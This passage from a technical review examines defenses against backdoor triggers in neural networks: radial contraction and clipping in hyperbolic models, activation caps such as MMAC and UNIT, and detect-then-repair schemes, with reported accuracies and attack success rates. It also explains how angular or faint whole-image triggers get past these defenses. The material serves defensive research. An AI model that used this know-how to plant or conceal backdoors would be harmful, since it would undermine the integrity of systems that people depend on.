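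A classifier that uses only the direction of a representation has no radial sensitivity, so the theorem's minimum is zero. A purely outward trigger would not affect such a classifier anyway. Some real models may be close to this. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) studied seven released hyperbolic models of images and text in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* and found at most small signs of hierarchy in the representations' distances from the center.

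A model could also be sensitive to distance only in the range the attacker needs. For example, a backdoor might activate beyond a distance of 3 in a model whose output hardly changes with radius closer in. An outward trigger would work well because it carries inputs past 3. But if nearly all clean inputs lie between 1 and 3, a strong radial defense could remove the trigger while hardly changing the outputs for clean inputs, even with a constant pull. Showing that outward triggers work is therefore not enough to apply the theorem to a real model. A defender would have to measure sensitivity over the range through which the defense moves clean inputs.

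### Triggers that don't push outward

In the theorem, the trigger moves each representation along its own ray from the center, but many real triggers shift representations in a shared direction. For example, on a flat line with the center at 0, a trigger that adds 2 to every representation moves a point at 3 outward to 5 and a point at −3 inward to −1. A radial defense that halves the distance from the center then moves the first point to 2.5, reducing its displacement from 2 to 0.5. It moves the second to −0.5, increasing its displacement from 2 to 2.5.

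Ahlers and colleagues found strong evidence of shared directions in ordinary classifiers. They inserted known triggers into 100 images, averaged the resulting shifts in representation, and subtracted this average from the representations of triggered images. For a sticker-like trigger on CIFAR-10, this raised recovered accuracy from 5.27% to 91.66% at the best of five layers, close to the clean accuracy of 91.84%. In 10 of 21 combinations of attack, data and network, subtracting the average at the best layer brought recovered accuracy within one percentage point of clean accuracy.

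These results show that a single shift can describe the effect of many triggers well. An outward push along each image's own ray would not generally be a single shift. The best layer for subtracting a trigger's shift varied between attacks, and one attack that warps the whole picture was hard to repair in the first two layers but easy in the third. These networks aren't hyperbolic, and the researchers knew the triggers in this test, so the results don't show how well a defender could do in practice.

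A trigger can also move a representation onto another ray without changing its distance from the center. A radial defense keeps every point on its current ray, so the triggered point would stay on the new one. If the model decides mainly by direction, the attack may still succeed even after a strong pull inward. Theorem 2 doesn't establish whether a radial defense would work against such triggers or how it would affect the model's sensitivity, because the theorem's recovery assumption concerns only outward triggers.

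### Detecting first, then contracting

A defender can also try to identify triggered inputs first and pull only their representations inward. If the detector is accurate, this leaves the outputs for most clean inputs unchanged. For example, if it flags 1% of clean inputs, regardless of their distance from the center, the average change in clean outputs and the theorem's minimum for that change would both be a hundredth of what they would be if the defense acted on every input. The defense would not protect against triggered inputs that the detector misses.

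If the detector uses only distance from the center, the combination is still a radial defense, but its profile has a jump. Suppose the defense leaves points within a distance of 2 alone and pulls all others inward by 1. A trigger of length 1 moves clean points at distances between 1 and 2 out to distances between 2 and 3, and the defense returns each of them to its starting point. Because of the jump, the profile has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. But the defense also moves clean points that lie between 2 and 3 without a trigger, and puts them where other clean points are. To avoid this, the detector must use information other than radius, such as direction or the representations at another layer.

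Allowing a jump also gets around a broader theorem. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts before they reach a language model cannot simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every prompt strictly safe. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't fall into separate pieces, and that a continuous score measures how unsafe each prompt is.

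The proof's idea also applies to points on a ray. Suppose every point closer than 2 is safe and the defense leaves them all alone. Points at 1.9, 1.99 and 1.999 then stay where they are. If the defense has no jumps, the point at exactly 2 must also stay put, although it is just outside the safe region. Hard clipping at 2 is one such defense, since it leaves safe points alone and moves all others to the boundary. The guaranteed failure can therefore be as small as a point landing on the boundary instead of inside it. With further assumptions about how steeply the danger score rises, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

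Their theorem does not cover discontinuous classifiers or systems that reject or redirect inputs, but such systems can still lose information. If a filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and turns an unsafe prompt into a safe one, it gives two different prompts the same output. Bhatt and colleagues prove a version of this for finite sets of prompts, without assuming continuity. Merging prompts does harm when the detector has flagged a normal prompt by mistake, but not when one of them really was an attack.

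In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) compared defending every input with defending only flagged ones. They capped activations in image classifiers, which isn't a radial defense, so the comparison doesn't test Theorem 2, but it does show the benefit of detection. Their detector runs each image through the original network and the capped one, and flags the image if the cap sharply reduces the original top class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

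On CIFAR-10 models without a backdoor, capping every input reduced accuracy from 91.41% to 87.47%. Using the capped network only for flagged images kept it at 88.99%. On models with a sticker-like backdoor, switching from capping every input to capping only flagged ones raised the clean accuracy from 88.42% to 89.42% and the recovered accuracy from 83.57% to 86.01%. Clean accuracy was higher with detection for five of the six attacks and about a point lower for the sixth, which warps the picture slightly.

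Detection preserved less accuracy than it could have because false alarms were especially harmful. After flagging an image, the defense rules out the original network's choice and uses the capped network's best remaining answer. A false alarm on an image that the original network classified correctly therefore guarantees an error. Accuracy fell from 91.41% to 88.99%, so the detector must have flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, about five times its nominal rate of 0.5%. Wang and colleagues set the threshold with only 50 clean images and warn that the actual rate may differ from the nominal one.

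Ahlers and colleagues also repair only flagged images, but their method relies on a separate detector. They argue that some systems can't just reject flagged inputs. A car, for example, can't ignore a traffic sign because it has a suspicious sticker on it. Their defense doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, and it refines its estimate of the trigger's effect as flagged images arrive. On CIFAR-10, its average recovered accuracy rose from 21.83% for the first triggered image to 72.78% for the tenth.

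False alarms contaminate this estimate. Recovered accuracy at the tenth image fell to 71.56% when 10% of the flagged images were clean, and to 68.52% when 20% were. The warping attack had the largest drop, from 71.44% to 59.00%. These figures cover only triggered images, so they don't measure the harm to clean images flagged by mistake. That harm could be considerable, because the method tries repairs layer by layer and accepts the first one that changes the label, which introduces an error if the model had classified the clean image correctly.

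There is no general guarantee that a detector will work. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models detection as a game in which an attacker changes a function's behavior on a randomly chosen trigger and a defender tries to recognize the trigger when it appears. If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances depend essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which measures how many inputs the class can label in every possible way. A defender with limited computing power can succeed whenever the class is efficiently learnable, and sometimes when it isn't. These results are encouraging for simple classes, but large neural networks typically have a very high VC dimension.

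### Retraining after the contraction

Theorem 2 compares the outputs of one fixed classifier before and after the defense moves its inputs. If the defender retrains the classifier on the contracted representations, the theorem no longer gives a minimum for the change in output. Retraining can fit the new classifier to clean points at their new positions.

Retraining the classifier could also restore the backdoor, because halving ρ is reversible. The new classifier could in principle double ρ again and then do exactly what the old one did, which would restore normal clean outputs along with the attacker's control over triggered inputs. Training on clean data doesn't require the classifier to restore the backdoor, but doesn't rule it out either. Hard clipping is different because retraining can't recover differences in radius beyond the limit. The new classifier would have to rely on direction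 to tell those points apart, which may be enough if radius carried little useful information.

Clipping during training can improve accuracy. In *Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers Are Super-Hyperbolic Classifiers*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2021) clipped representations at ρ = 1, the same limit as in the table above, and reached 94.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.82% for a hyperbolic model with a much looser limit. They didn't test backdoors. A proper test would retrain two copies of a backdoored model on the same clean data, one with the contraction and one without, because retraining alone can weaken a backdoor.

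A defender who controls training from the start can limit the model's sensitivity directly, without moving any representations. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a 2026 conference paper, analyzes a penalty on how quickly the model's output changes with its input. For a simpler method that behaves like a very wide neural network, it proves that the penalty weakens the model's response to poisoned examples but also makes it less able to fit ordinary data. This trade-off doesn't depend on hyperbolic space or a radial profile. In experiments on image classifiers, combining the penalty with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) suppressed the poisoning.

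## How much do a model's predictions depend on distance from the center?

If a model's predictions depend mainly on direction, a radial defense has little effect on them, whether the input is clean or triggered. How much distance matters depends on the model's final layers and on how far its representations lie from the center. The most direct test is in *Angular Gradient Sign Method* (Jo, Yang and Kim, 2026), where changing only the distance did not affect a hyperbolic image classifier's accuracy, but changing the direction cut it by more than half.

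### Scaling a vector in a linear classifier

Multiplying a representation by any positive factor doesn't change the predicted class if the final layer computes weighted sums without adding a constant. The factor can differ between inputs, as it does under norm clipping, because the classifier only compares scores for the same input.

Models usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, if the leading class's score is higher by g, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), so shrinking this lead makes the model less confident.

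The table shows this for a model that scores "stop" as 3x + 0.5y and "speed limit" as x + 2y. The last column adds a bias of 2 to the "speed limit" score. A bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of the input.

| Representation | "Stop" | "Speed limit" | Probability of "stop" | "Speed limit" with a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 13.5 | 10 | 97% | 12 |
| (2, 1.5) | 6.75 | 5 | 85% | 7 |
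| (0.4, 0.3) | 1.35 | 1 | 59% | 3 |

The model chooses "stop" in every row without the bias, but only in the first row with it. The prediction flips when the vector shrinks below 57% of its original length, because the lead of 3.5 then falls below 2. At the center, only the biases remain, so the model assigns every input to the class with the largest bias.

Pulling representations toward the average clean representation, rather than the origin, can change predictions even in a model without biases. Moving a representation x halfway to a center c gives x/2 + c/2. Like a bias, the c/2 term adds the same amount to a class's score for every input.

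Representations contracted at an earlier layer pass through more layers with biases before reaching the output. Many layers compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. Halving the input to such a layer halves its output only if the layer has no biases, and most networks have biases throughout.

### Classifiers that compare hyperbolic distances

Many hyperbolic classifiers give each class a prototype, a representative point in the ball, and choose the class with the nearest prototype. Li, Kuno and colleagues (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Hyperbolic Representation Learning for Multiclass Data*, prove that distance from the center stops mattering in these classifiers once a representation is far enough out. If it lies at a hyperbolic distance r from the center, its distance to a prototype w is approximately

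r + b(w),

where b(w) depends on the prototype and on the representation's direction, but not on r. The error shrinks in proportion to e^(−2r), so each further unit of distance divides it by about 7. Since r is the same for every class, it drops out of the comparison.

Suppose the prototypes for "dog" and "poodle" lie on the same ray, at distances of 1 and 3 from the center. A representation on that ray at a distance of 5 is 4 away from "dog" and 2 away from "poodle". Pulling it in to 4 reduces both distances by 1, so the model still chooses "poodle", and with the same confidence. Pulling it in to 1.5 puts it 0.5 away from "dog" and 1.5 away from "poodle", so the model chooses "dog" instead.

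Both raw scores changed by 1 in the first of these moves. A model can therefore satisfy the radial sensitivity assumption in Baheri's theorem over this range while its predictions and probabilities stay the same.

Differences in the prototypes' distances from the center act much like biases. If all prototypes lie at the same distance, the nearest is always the one at the smallest angle to the representation, so the predicted class depends only on the representation's direction and not on its distance from the center. Li and colleagues prove the same result for prototypes on the boundary of the ball, using a score adapted to points at infinite distance.

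A task in which only distance from the center matters is also easy to construct. Murari and colleagues tested their robust hyperbolic networks on an artificial data set with one class in a disk around the center and the other in a ring farther out. The ideal boundary is a circle midway across the gap. Halving every point's hyperbolic distance from the center would move the whole ring inside that circle, so a classifier with the ideal boundary would misclassify every point in the ring.

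### Radial and angular shifts in a trained network

Jo and colleagues studied Poincaré ResNet-32, an image classifier whose layers all work in hyperbolic space. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. They limited the change to 8/255 of the brightness range. They then split the resulting shift in each image's representation into a radial part, along the ray from the center, and an angular part, at right angles to that ray.

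For example, suppose the attack moves a representation from (3, 4) to (4, 2), a shift of (1, −2). The unit vector from the center toward (3, 4) is (0.6, 0.8), and the shift's component in that direction is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The radial part is therefore (−0.6, −0.8), and the angular part is the remainder, (1.6, −1.2). Jo and colleagues applied each part separately and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100.

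| Change to the representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.44% |
| Radial part of the FGSM shift | 53.44% |
| Angular part of the FGSM shift | 25.56% |
| Whole FGSM shift | 19.67% |
| Attack designed to maximize the angular part | 13.93% |

The attack in the last row, which gives the paper its title, changes the pixels again to push the representation as far as possible in the angular direction.

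CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so the network classified 5,344 correctly both with and without the radial shift. Either the network hardly uses distance, or the radial shifts were too small to matter. We can't tell which, because Jo and colleagues don't report the size of the shifts. The shifts may well have been small, since most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given ray. Van Spengler and colleagues trained similar networks that end with 32 channels. In 32 dimensions, a random step typically moves about 18% of its length along the ray. A defense that halves the distance from the center could make a much larger radial change than this attack did.

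Adding the radial part of the shift to the angular part lowered accuracy by about six more points. Simple geometry could explain this even if the network's predictions depend only on direction. In the example, a sideways movement of 2 turns the vector by 22° if its length along the original ray is still 5, but by 27° if the radial part has shortened that length to 4. A radial defense wouldn't cause this extra turn because it moves a triggered representation along its current ray.

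If the network's choice of label really doesn't depend on distance, contraction would reduce its confidence more than its accuracy. Jo and colleagues write that radial shifts lower confidence without changing labels, but they report confidence measurements only for the two full attacks. Lower confidence would be a problem for a system that refuses to answer when it is unsure. After uniform scaling in a linear model without biases, a defender could fix this by scaling the scores back up, but this wouldn't work after clipping because the original lengths are lost.

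A radial defense can't reverse a trigger that changes a representation's direction. The experiment suggests that such triggers could be effective, because the angular part of the attacks caused nearly all the damage. But the experiment attacked a clean network and computed each image's attack separately. An attacker who plants a backdoor controls some of the training data and could teach the model to respond to distance from the center. The results therefore don't establish that real triggers work mainly by changing direction.

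Jo and colleagues found a similar pattern in HyCoCLIP, a hyperbolic model that matches images with captions. On a standard set of captioned photographs, the smaller version of the model ranked the right image among its top five for 55.1% of captions. FGSM reduced this to 11.2% and the angular attack to 8.2%. In a larger version, the angular attack also moved representations by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.31 for FGSM, so some of its advantage may come from the size of the movement rather than its direction.

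### How close to the edge do representations get?

The mismatch between Euclidean and hyperbolic distance can hide a trigger only if representations lie near the edge of the space. In their July 2026 audit of seven released models, Kim and colleagues found that none placed representations near it. The models belong to three families, MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, which all place images and text in a shared hyperbolic space.

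The models differ in curvature, so Kim and colleagues compare them by a dimensionless radius, u = √c ρ, where c is the strength of the curvature and ρ is the length of the representation in the Lorentz model, another coordinate system for hyperbolic space. At radius u, the geometry stretches distances around the center by a factor of u/arsinh(u) compared with flat space. The table shows the largest value they measured for any image in each family, along with the equivalent Euclidean radius in the Poincaré ball, where the edge is at 1.

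| Model family | Largest u | Radius in the Poincaré ball | Stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyCoCLIP | 0.206 | 0.10 | 0.7% |
| MERU | 0.292 | 0.14 | 1.4% |
| PHyCLIP | 0.367 | 0.18 | 2.2% |
| Point where stretching reaches 10% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 10% |

The same small outward step in the ball covers only about 3% more hyperbolic distance at a radius of 0.18 than at the center, but about ten times as much at 0.95.

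An attacker would gain almost nothing from the curvature of these models. After rescaling to the standard ball, the farthest image in the audit was at a hyperbolic distance of 0.36 from the center. An outward trigger of length 1 would move it to 1.36, nearly four times as far, and a detector could pick this up using either measure of distance. The attacker could use a smaller trigger or one that moves representations sideways, but such a trigger would behave much as it does in an ordinary model.

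Defenses designed for the edge would also have little effect. Clipping at a hyperbolic distance of 2 from the center would change none of these representations, and it would miss any trigger that moves them outward by less than about 1.6. A defender could choose a much lower limit, but it would hardly matter whether that limit was hyperbolic or Euclidean. Kim and colleagues checked pairs of representations in one MERU model and one HyCoCLIP model, and the two measures of distance differed by at most 0.26% for 95% of the pairs.

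All three families set a minimum curvature of 0.1, and Kim and colleagues tested whether this minimum kept the representations near the center. When they retrained the larger HyCoCLIP model with a minimum of 0.001, its curvature fell to about 0.009. Its representations also grew longer, so the average u for images fell only from 0.202 to 0.195. In the equivalent MERU model, the average u for images fell from 0.297 to 0.178.

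Representations can temporarily move farther from the center during training. In runs without the part of the training objective that encourages a hierarchy, the average u peaked at 1.6 to 1.7 (a radius of about 0.56 in the ball) within the first 2,000 steps, then fell to between 0.33 and 0.35 by about step 11,000.

Kim and colleagues say other designs, training methods or data could produce different results. They tested only models without a known backdoor. An attacker who trains the whole model could place triggered representations wherever the architecture allows, even if clean ones stay near the center.

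Distance could matter even in a nearly flat region. The audited models represent a general concept as a cone that should contain its more specific examples. The cone widens as the concept moves toward the center, with a half-angle of arcsin(0.2/u), or 90° if u is 0.2 or less. Pulling a concept in from u = 0.4 to u = 0.2 would increase the half-angle from 30° to 90°, and the model might then accept many unrelated images as examples of the concept.

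*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an image classifier that uses such cones to decide which concepts apply to an image. When the researchers tried it with features from CLIP, an ordinary model of images and text whose features all have the same length, all the concepts had equally narrow cones. The classifier could then use only angles, and it did substantially worse than with HyCoCLIP's features. It isn't clear how much of HyCoCLIP's advantage came from distance, though, because Kim and colleagues found that the cones in the trained models were fully or almost fully open.

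### Clipping during training

In some hyperbolic image classifiers, representations reach the edge of the Poincaré ball, and this can stop the classifier from learning. Guo and colleagues studied classifiers that compute an ordinary representation, map it into the ball, and measure its distance from a boundary for each class. Moving the representation farther from the correct class's boundary increases the model's confidence, so training pushes representations outward.

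The training signal for a point x in the ball includes the factor (1 − ‖x‖²)²/4, which is 0.25 at the center and 0.0024 at a radius of 0.95, about a hundred times smaller. Near the edge, the layers that produce the representation receive almost no signal, so a misclassified image can get stuck there.

Guo and colleagues solved this problem by limiting the length of the ordinary representation before mapping it into the ball:

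CLIP(x; r) = min{1, r/‖x‖} · x.

The limit r corresponds to a hyperbolic distance of 2r from the center. The clipped models had r = 1, which keeps every point within a hyperbolic distance of 2, or a Euclidean radius of 0.76. The factor in the training signal therefore never falls below 0.044. The unclipped models in the comparison had a limit of 15, which is there only to prevent numerical errors and lets the factor fall almost to zero.

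The table compares the test accuracy of these models with that of ordinary Euclidean classifiers and of a softer method that penalizes points far from the center.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, limit of 15 | 88.82% | 72.26% | 65.74% |
| Hyperbolic, penalty on distance | 92.71% | 73.34% | not reported |
| Hyperbolic, limit of 1 | 94.76% | 75.88% | 68.45% |
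| Euclidean | 94.81% | 76.24% | 69.82% |

Clipping nearly closed the gap between the hyperbolic and Euclidean classifiers. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the clipping limit was too small, especially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They suggest that the space no longer had enough room to separate the classes. In two dimensions, the circle at a hyperbolic distance of 2 from the center has a circumference of 22.8, compared with 3.3 at a distance of 0.5.

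A suitable limit on distance from the center may preserve most of a hierarchy. When Guo and colleagues used hyperbolic space to reconstruct the noun hierarchy of WordNet, their accuracy score was 0.860 with such a limit, called clipping, and 0.851 without it. A flat space with the same number of dimensions scored 0.059.

These results are weak evidence about clipping as a backdoor defense. The models were trained with the limit from the start, so they could learn to arrange their classes within it. Adding the same limit to an already trained model could move many representations far from the positions its classifier learned to use. Guo and colleagues also didn't plant any triggers, and a model trained on poisoned data under a limit could learn a trigger that changes the direction of representations instead of increasing their distance from the center.

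Representations may not drift outward in every hyperbolic classifier. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, if there are three or more prototypes inside the ball and they don't all lie on one line, a representation may move outward, turn toward a favorable direction for its class, and then slowly return. If the prototypes lie on the boundary, the representation keeps moving outward forever. Even when the outward push persists, the distance from the center grows only as half the logarithm of training time, so training a hundred times longer adds about 2.3. The analysis assumes each representation can move independently, whereas a real network moves them all together by changing its weights.

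### Newer ways to control distance

Developers of hyperbolic models still limit distance, mainly to keep training stable. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) presents a method for updating a model while keeping its stored representations usable. The method clips the old model's representations at a length of 1.0 and the new model's at 1.2, which lets the new ones lie somewhat farther from the center.

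*Emotion Collider* (2026), a model for recognizing sentiment, has a much looser limit, at 95% of the ball's radius. Clipping affected a median of 0.08% of representations across three training runs. Such a limit would hardly disturb clean inputs, but it would act on a trigger only after the trigger had pushed a representation almost to the edge.

Other methods rescale every representation. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that learn by trial and error. Limiting how much the last layer before the hyperbolic part could stretch its input didn't stop representations from growing, because earlier layers could still enlarge them. The researchers instead chose RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. It turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13). RMSNorm gives all vectors that point in the same direction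 the same output, while norm clipping does this only for vectors that reach its limit.

RMSNorm would cancel any backdoor trigger that only lengthened the vector at that layer, but a trigger that changed the vector's direction would get through. RMSNorm would also remove any useful information in the vector's length. The paper doesn't test RMSNorm as a backdoor defense.

### Robustness to other attacks

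Clipping made hyperbolic classifiers more robust to small pixel changes in one set of tests. Guo and colleagues trained models to recognize handwritten digits, including digits altered by a weak FGSM attack, and then tested the models against stronger attacks. At four times the attack strength used in training, accuracy was 46.57% for the unclipped hyperbolic model, 74.97% for the clipped one and 67.85% for a Euclidean one. At twice the training strength, the Euclidean model was slightly more accurate than the clipped one (94.51% against 93.34%).

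Clipping also made confidence a better guide to whether an image was unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, then measured the share of images from six other collections that it also accepted. The unclipped model accepted 96.49% of them, so its confidence did not help separate them from familiar images. The clipped model accepted 43.74%, and a Euclidean model accepted 49.56%. This could help a defender who looks for unusual inputs, but a backdoored model is often very confident about a triggered image.

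Networks with hyperbolic layers throughout aren't consistently more robust to attack than ordinary ones. When van Spengler and colleagues attacked both kinds on CIFAR-10, the 20-layer versions were about equally robust, but the 32-layer hyperbolic network was noticeably more robust than the Euclidean one. The two kinds also made different mistakes. Attacks more easily made the hyperbolic networks mistake dogs for cats, and the Euclidean ones mistake trucks for ships.

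Training on attacks that target direction isn't clearly better than training on ordinary ones. Jo and colleagues trained 20-layer hyperbolic networks on images altered by either FGSM or their angular attack, then tested them against the angular attack. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on FGSM images was slightly more accurate (52.46% against 51.07%). On CIFAR-100, the network trained on angular attacks was more accurate (25.66% against 23.61%), but it was about a percentage point less accurate on clean images.

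## How do limits on activations and channels work in image classifiers, and what do they cost?

In ordinary image classifiers, which have no built-in center like that of the Poincaré ball, defenders usually limit representations one neuron or channel at a time. Some defenses cap each activation, while others remove the channels that could respond most strongly to a small change in the input. In tests from 2022 to 2024, both approaches stopped most triggers from working. On CIFAR-10, caps usually lowered clean accuracy by two to four percentage points, even in models without a backdoor, and they were unreliable against a faint trigger spread over the whole image.

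### Capping one activation

Most image networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so activations have no upper limit. A cap adds one by replacing each output h with

min(h, z),

where z is the limit. In a convolutional layer, all the neurons in a channel usually share one limit. The model's weights don't change.

Suppose a neuron's output lies between 0 and 5 for clean images, and the model multiplies it by 2 when computing the score for the attacker's class. If a trigger raises the output to 20, the neuron adds 40 to that score. With the output limited to 4, the neuron can add at most 8. A clean image with an output of 3 still adds 6, but one with an output of 5 now adds 8 instead of 10. Later layers also can't use this neuron to distinguish outputs of 4 and 5.

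Like hard clipping, which Baheri's theorem doesn't cover, caps leave a clean input unchanged if it stays within the limits. But the input has to stay within every limit, and a typical network has thousands of channels. If each of 100 limits independently affected a random 1% of clean images, about 63% of clean images would exceed at least one. Caps can therefore disturb many clean images even if each limit is rarely exceeded.

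### Three ways to choose the limits

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check directly whether a limit stops it, so the usual approach is to lower the limits until the model starts to do worse on clean images. Three methods do this in different ways.

MM-BM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *MM-BD*, makes the limits themselves small. It minimizes

average of (capped score − original score)² + λ × (‖z₂‖ + ‖z₃‖ + …),

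where each z is the list of limits for one layer and the average covers all classes and clean images. The first term keeps the scores on clean images close to their original values, while the second pushes the limits down. The limits start so high that they have no effect. The method adjusts λ automatically to keep accuracy on the clean images above a chosen level, which was 95% in the experiments.

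MMAC, a later method from the same group, keeps the first term but replaces the second. For each class, it searches for images that give the class the largest possible lead over all the others. These images start as random pixels and needn't look like anything. MMAC then adjusts the limits to reduce these leads, searches again, and repeats. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) explain that they made this change because MM-BM treats unusually large leads as the sign of a backdoor but doesn't limit them directly. Because the search is slow, MMAC took about 274 seconds to process one model, compared with 25 for MM-BM.

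*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) fits a tight range to each neuron's activation. Each limit starts at the neuron's average clean activation plus four standard deviations. The method then minimizes the classification error on clean images plus α times the sum of the limits. After every step, it checks accuracy on a separate set of clean images. It halves α if accuracy has fallen by more than an allowed amount, normally two percentage points, and doubles it otherwise. It keeps the lowest limits that kept accuracy within the allowed drop.

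| Method | What it preserves on clean images | What it makes small |
|---|---|---|
| MM-BM | The original scores | The limits |
| MMAC | The original scores | The largest lead each class can reach on any image |
| UNIT | The correct labels | The limits, within an allowed loss of accuracy |

A simpler rule sets each neuron's limit the same number of standard deviations above its average activation. Cheng and colleagues tested this rule against DFST, an attack whose trigger is a sunlit look. At 3.5 standard deviations, clean accuracy was about 90%, but the attack still succeeded about 20% of the time. At 1.5, attack success fell to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. UNIT, which chooses each limit separately, also reduced attack success to 4% but kept clean accuracy at 91.6%.

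### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared MM-BM, MMAC and MMDF on six attacks. MMDF, described earlier, combines detection and capping, and uses the capped model only for the images it flags.

Two of the triggers are small patches, one pasted over the image (BadNets) and one blended into it. WaNet warps the image slightly, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image. The clean-label attack poisons images without changing their labels. The chessboard trigger adds a faint pattern to the whole image. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by recovered accuracy.

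| Trigger | No defense | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.41% / 0.57% | 1.49% / 86.53% | 2.21% / 83.57% | 0.09% / 86.01% |
| Blended patch | 95.08% / 4.67% | 3.45% / 86.92% | 4.00% / 85.18% | 1.24% / 86.92% |
| WaNet | 96.25% / 3.48% | 9.85% / 78.23% | 4.24% / 84.20% | 2.66% / 85.02% |
| Input-aware | 94.26% / 5.50% | 1.57% / 79.75% | 1.70% / 81.86% | 3.37% / 80.81% |
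| Clean-label | 94.13% / 5.72% | 1.79% / 85.79% | 1.74% / 85.76% | 0.01% / 86.81% |
| Chessboard | 99.26% / 0.59% | 81.77% / 14.19% | 26.19% / 52.12% | 0.45% / 67.35% |

All three methods worked well on the first five triggers. For BadNets, MMAC reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 2.21% and brought recovered accuracy within five points of clean accuracy. About 14% of triggered images got a label that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one, but a model with 88% clean accuracy would mislabel many of these images even without the trigger.

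MMDF's attack success rates make its repairs look better than they are. An undefended model assigns nearly all triggered images to the attacker's class. When MMDF flags an image, it rules out the class that the uncapped model chose, so a flagged image that was assigned to the attacker's class can't count as a successful attack, even if its new label is wrong. For the chessboard trigger, MMDF's attack success rate was only 0.45%, but about a third of the images still got a wrong label.

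The caps also reduced clean accuracy. With MMAC, it fell from 91.63% to 88.42% for models with the BadNets backdoor, and by 1.7 to 3.3 points across the six attacks. The loss was largest, at 3.94 points, for models without a backdoor, which gained nothing from the defense. A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor risks this loss.

MMAC reduced the accuracy of clean models by an amount that varied with the data. Accuracy fell from 94.86% to 90.08% for German traffic signs, but only from 67.49% to 66.38% for CIFAR-100 and from 57.92% to 57.42% for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

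Limiting activations can even improve accuracy in a model that has overfitted for reasons other than an attack, such as having far more training examples of some classes than of others. Wang, Miller and Kesidis achieved this by training the limits on the correct labels instead of requiring them to preserve the model's original scores. Part of the accuracy loss from MMAC may therefore come from how it chooses the limits.

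MM-BM, MMAC and MMDF need more clean images than the published results table suggests. The table lists 50 for each method, but the text of *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* gives 50 per class, or 500 in all for CIFAR-10. The table also lists five images for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so its figures are probably per class. Even 500 images is a small amount, about 1% of CIFAR-10's training set.

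### Why a faint trigger can get through

The chessboard trigger changes pixels by only 3/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for most people to notice. After MMAC, it still succeeded 26.19% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 36.49 points between models. Success rates can't be negative, so with a spread this wide, the caps probably stopped the attack almost completely in some models and did little in others, and a buyer with only one model can't rely on the average.

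Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing the largest activation in each channel for clean and triggered images. The BadNets patch raised these maximums well above the clean values, but the chessboard pattern raised them only slightly. A limit low enough to stop the chessboard trigger would therefore also affect many clean images.

The caps miss the trigger because its changes are small, but many small changes may add up to reverse the model's decision. The researchers didn't test this. Suppose an attacker needs to raise a score by 10, and every activation counts toward the score with a weight of 1. A patch might raise one activation from 3 to 13, and a cap at 4 would remove nine-tenths of that increase. A pattern spread over the whole picture might instead raise 100 activations from 3 to 3.1, which also adds 10 to the score, but a cap at 4 would remove none of it. Lowering the cap to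 3.05 would remove half the increase, but it would also clip every clean activation above 3.05. A defender who knew the direction of the combined shift could remove that shift without lowering every cap.

MMAC's results fit this explanation. MMAC limits the leads that many activations produce together, while MM-BM makes each limit small without considering how the activations combine, and MMAC did much better against this trigger. But MMAC also did better against WaNet, and the two methods start from different limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

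I-BAU looks for small changes to images that make the model fail, then retrains the model to resist them. In the same experiments, it reduced the chessboard backdoor's success rate to 3.16%, with a recovered accuracy of 84.59% and a clean accuracy of 89.62%, so this backdoor isn't unusually hard to remove by other means. I-BAU did worse on the clean-label attack, which still succeeded 35.59% of the time. Caps and retraining failed on different triggers, which is a reason to combine them.

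### What a tighter limit buys

UNIT lets the defender choose how much accuracy to give up. Cheng and colleagues tested several settings against a Trojan attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to produce large activations in selected neurons.

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.73% | 100.00% |
| 0.01 points | 94.08% | 4.01% |
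| 0.1 points | 93.89% | 3.56% |
| 2 points | 92.38% | 2.17% |
| 5 points | 88.36% | 1.40% |
| 10 points | 84.21% | 1.12% |

Almost all of the benefit came with the first 0.65 points of lost accuracy. Losing nearly ten more points of accuracy reduced the attack success rate by less than three points. But this is close to an ideal case for caps, because the trigger relies on the large activations that caps remove. Tighter limits may help more against a subtler trigger.

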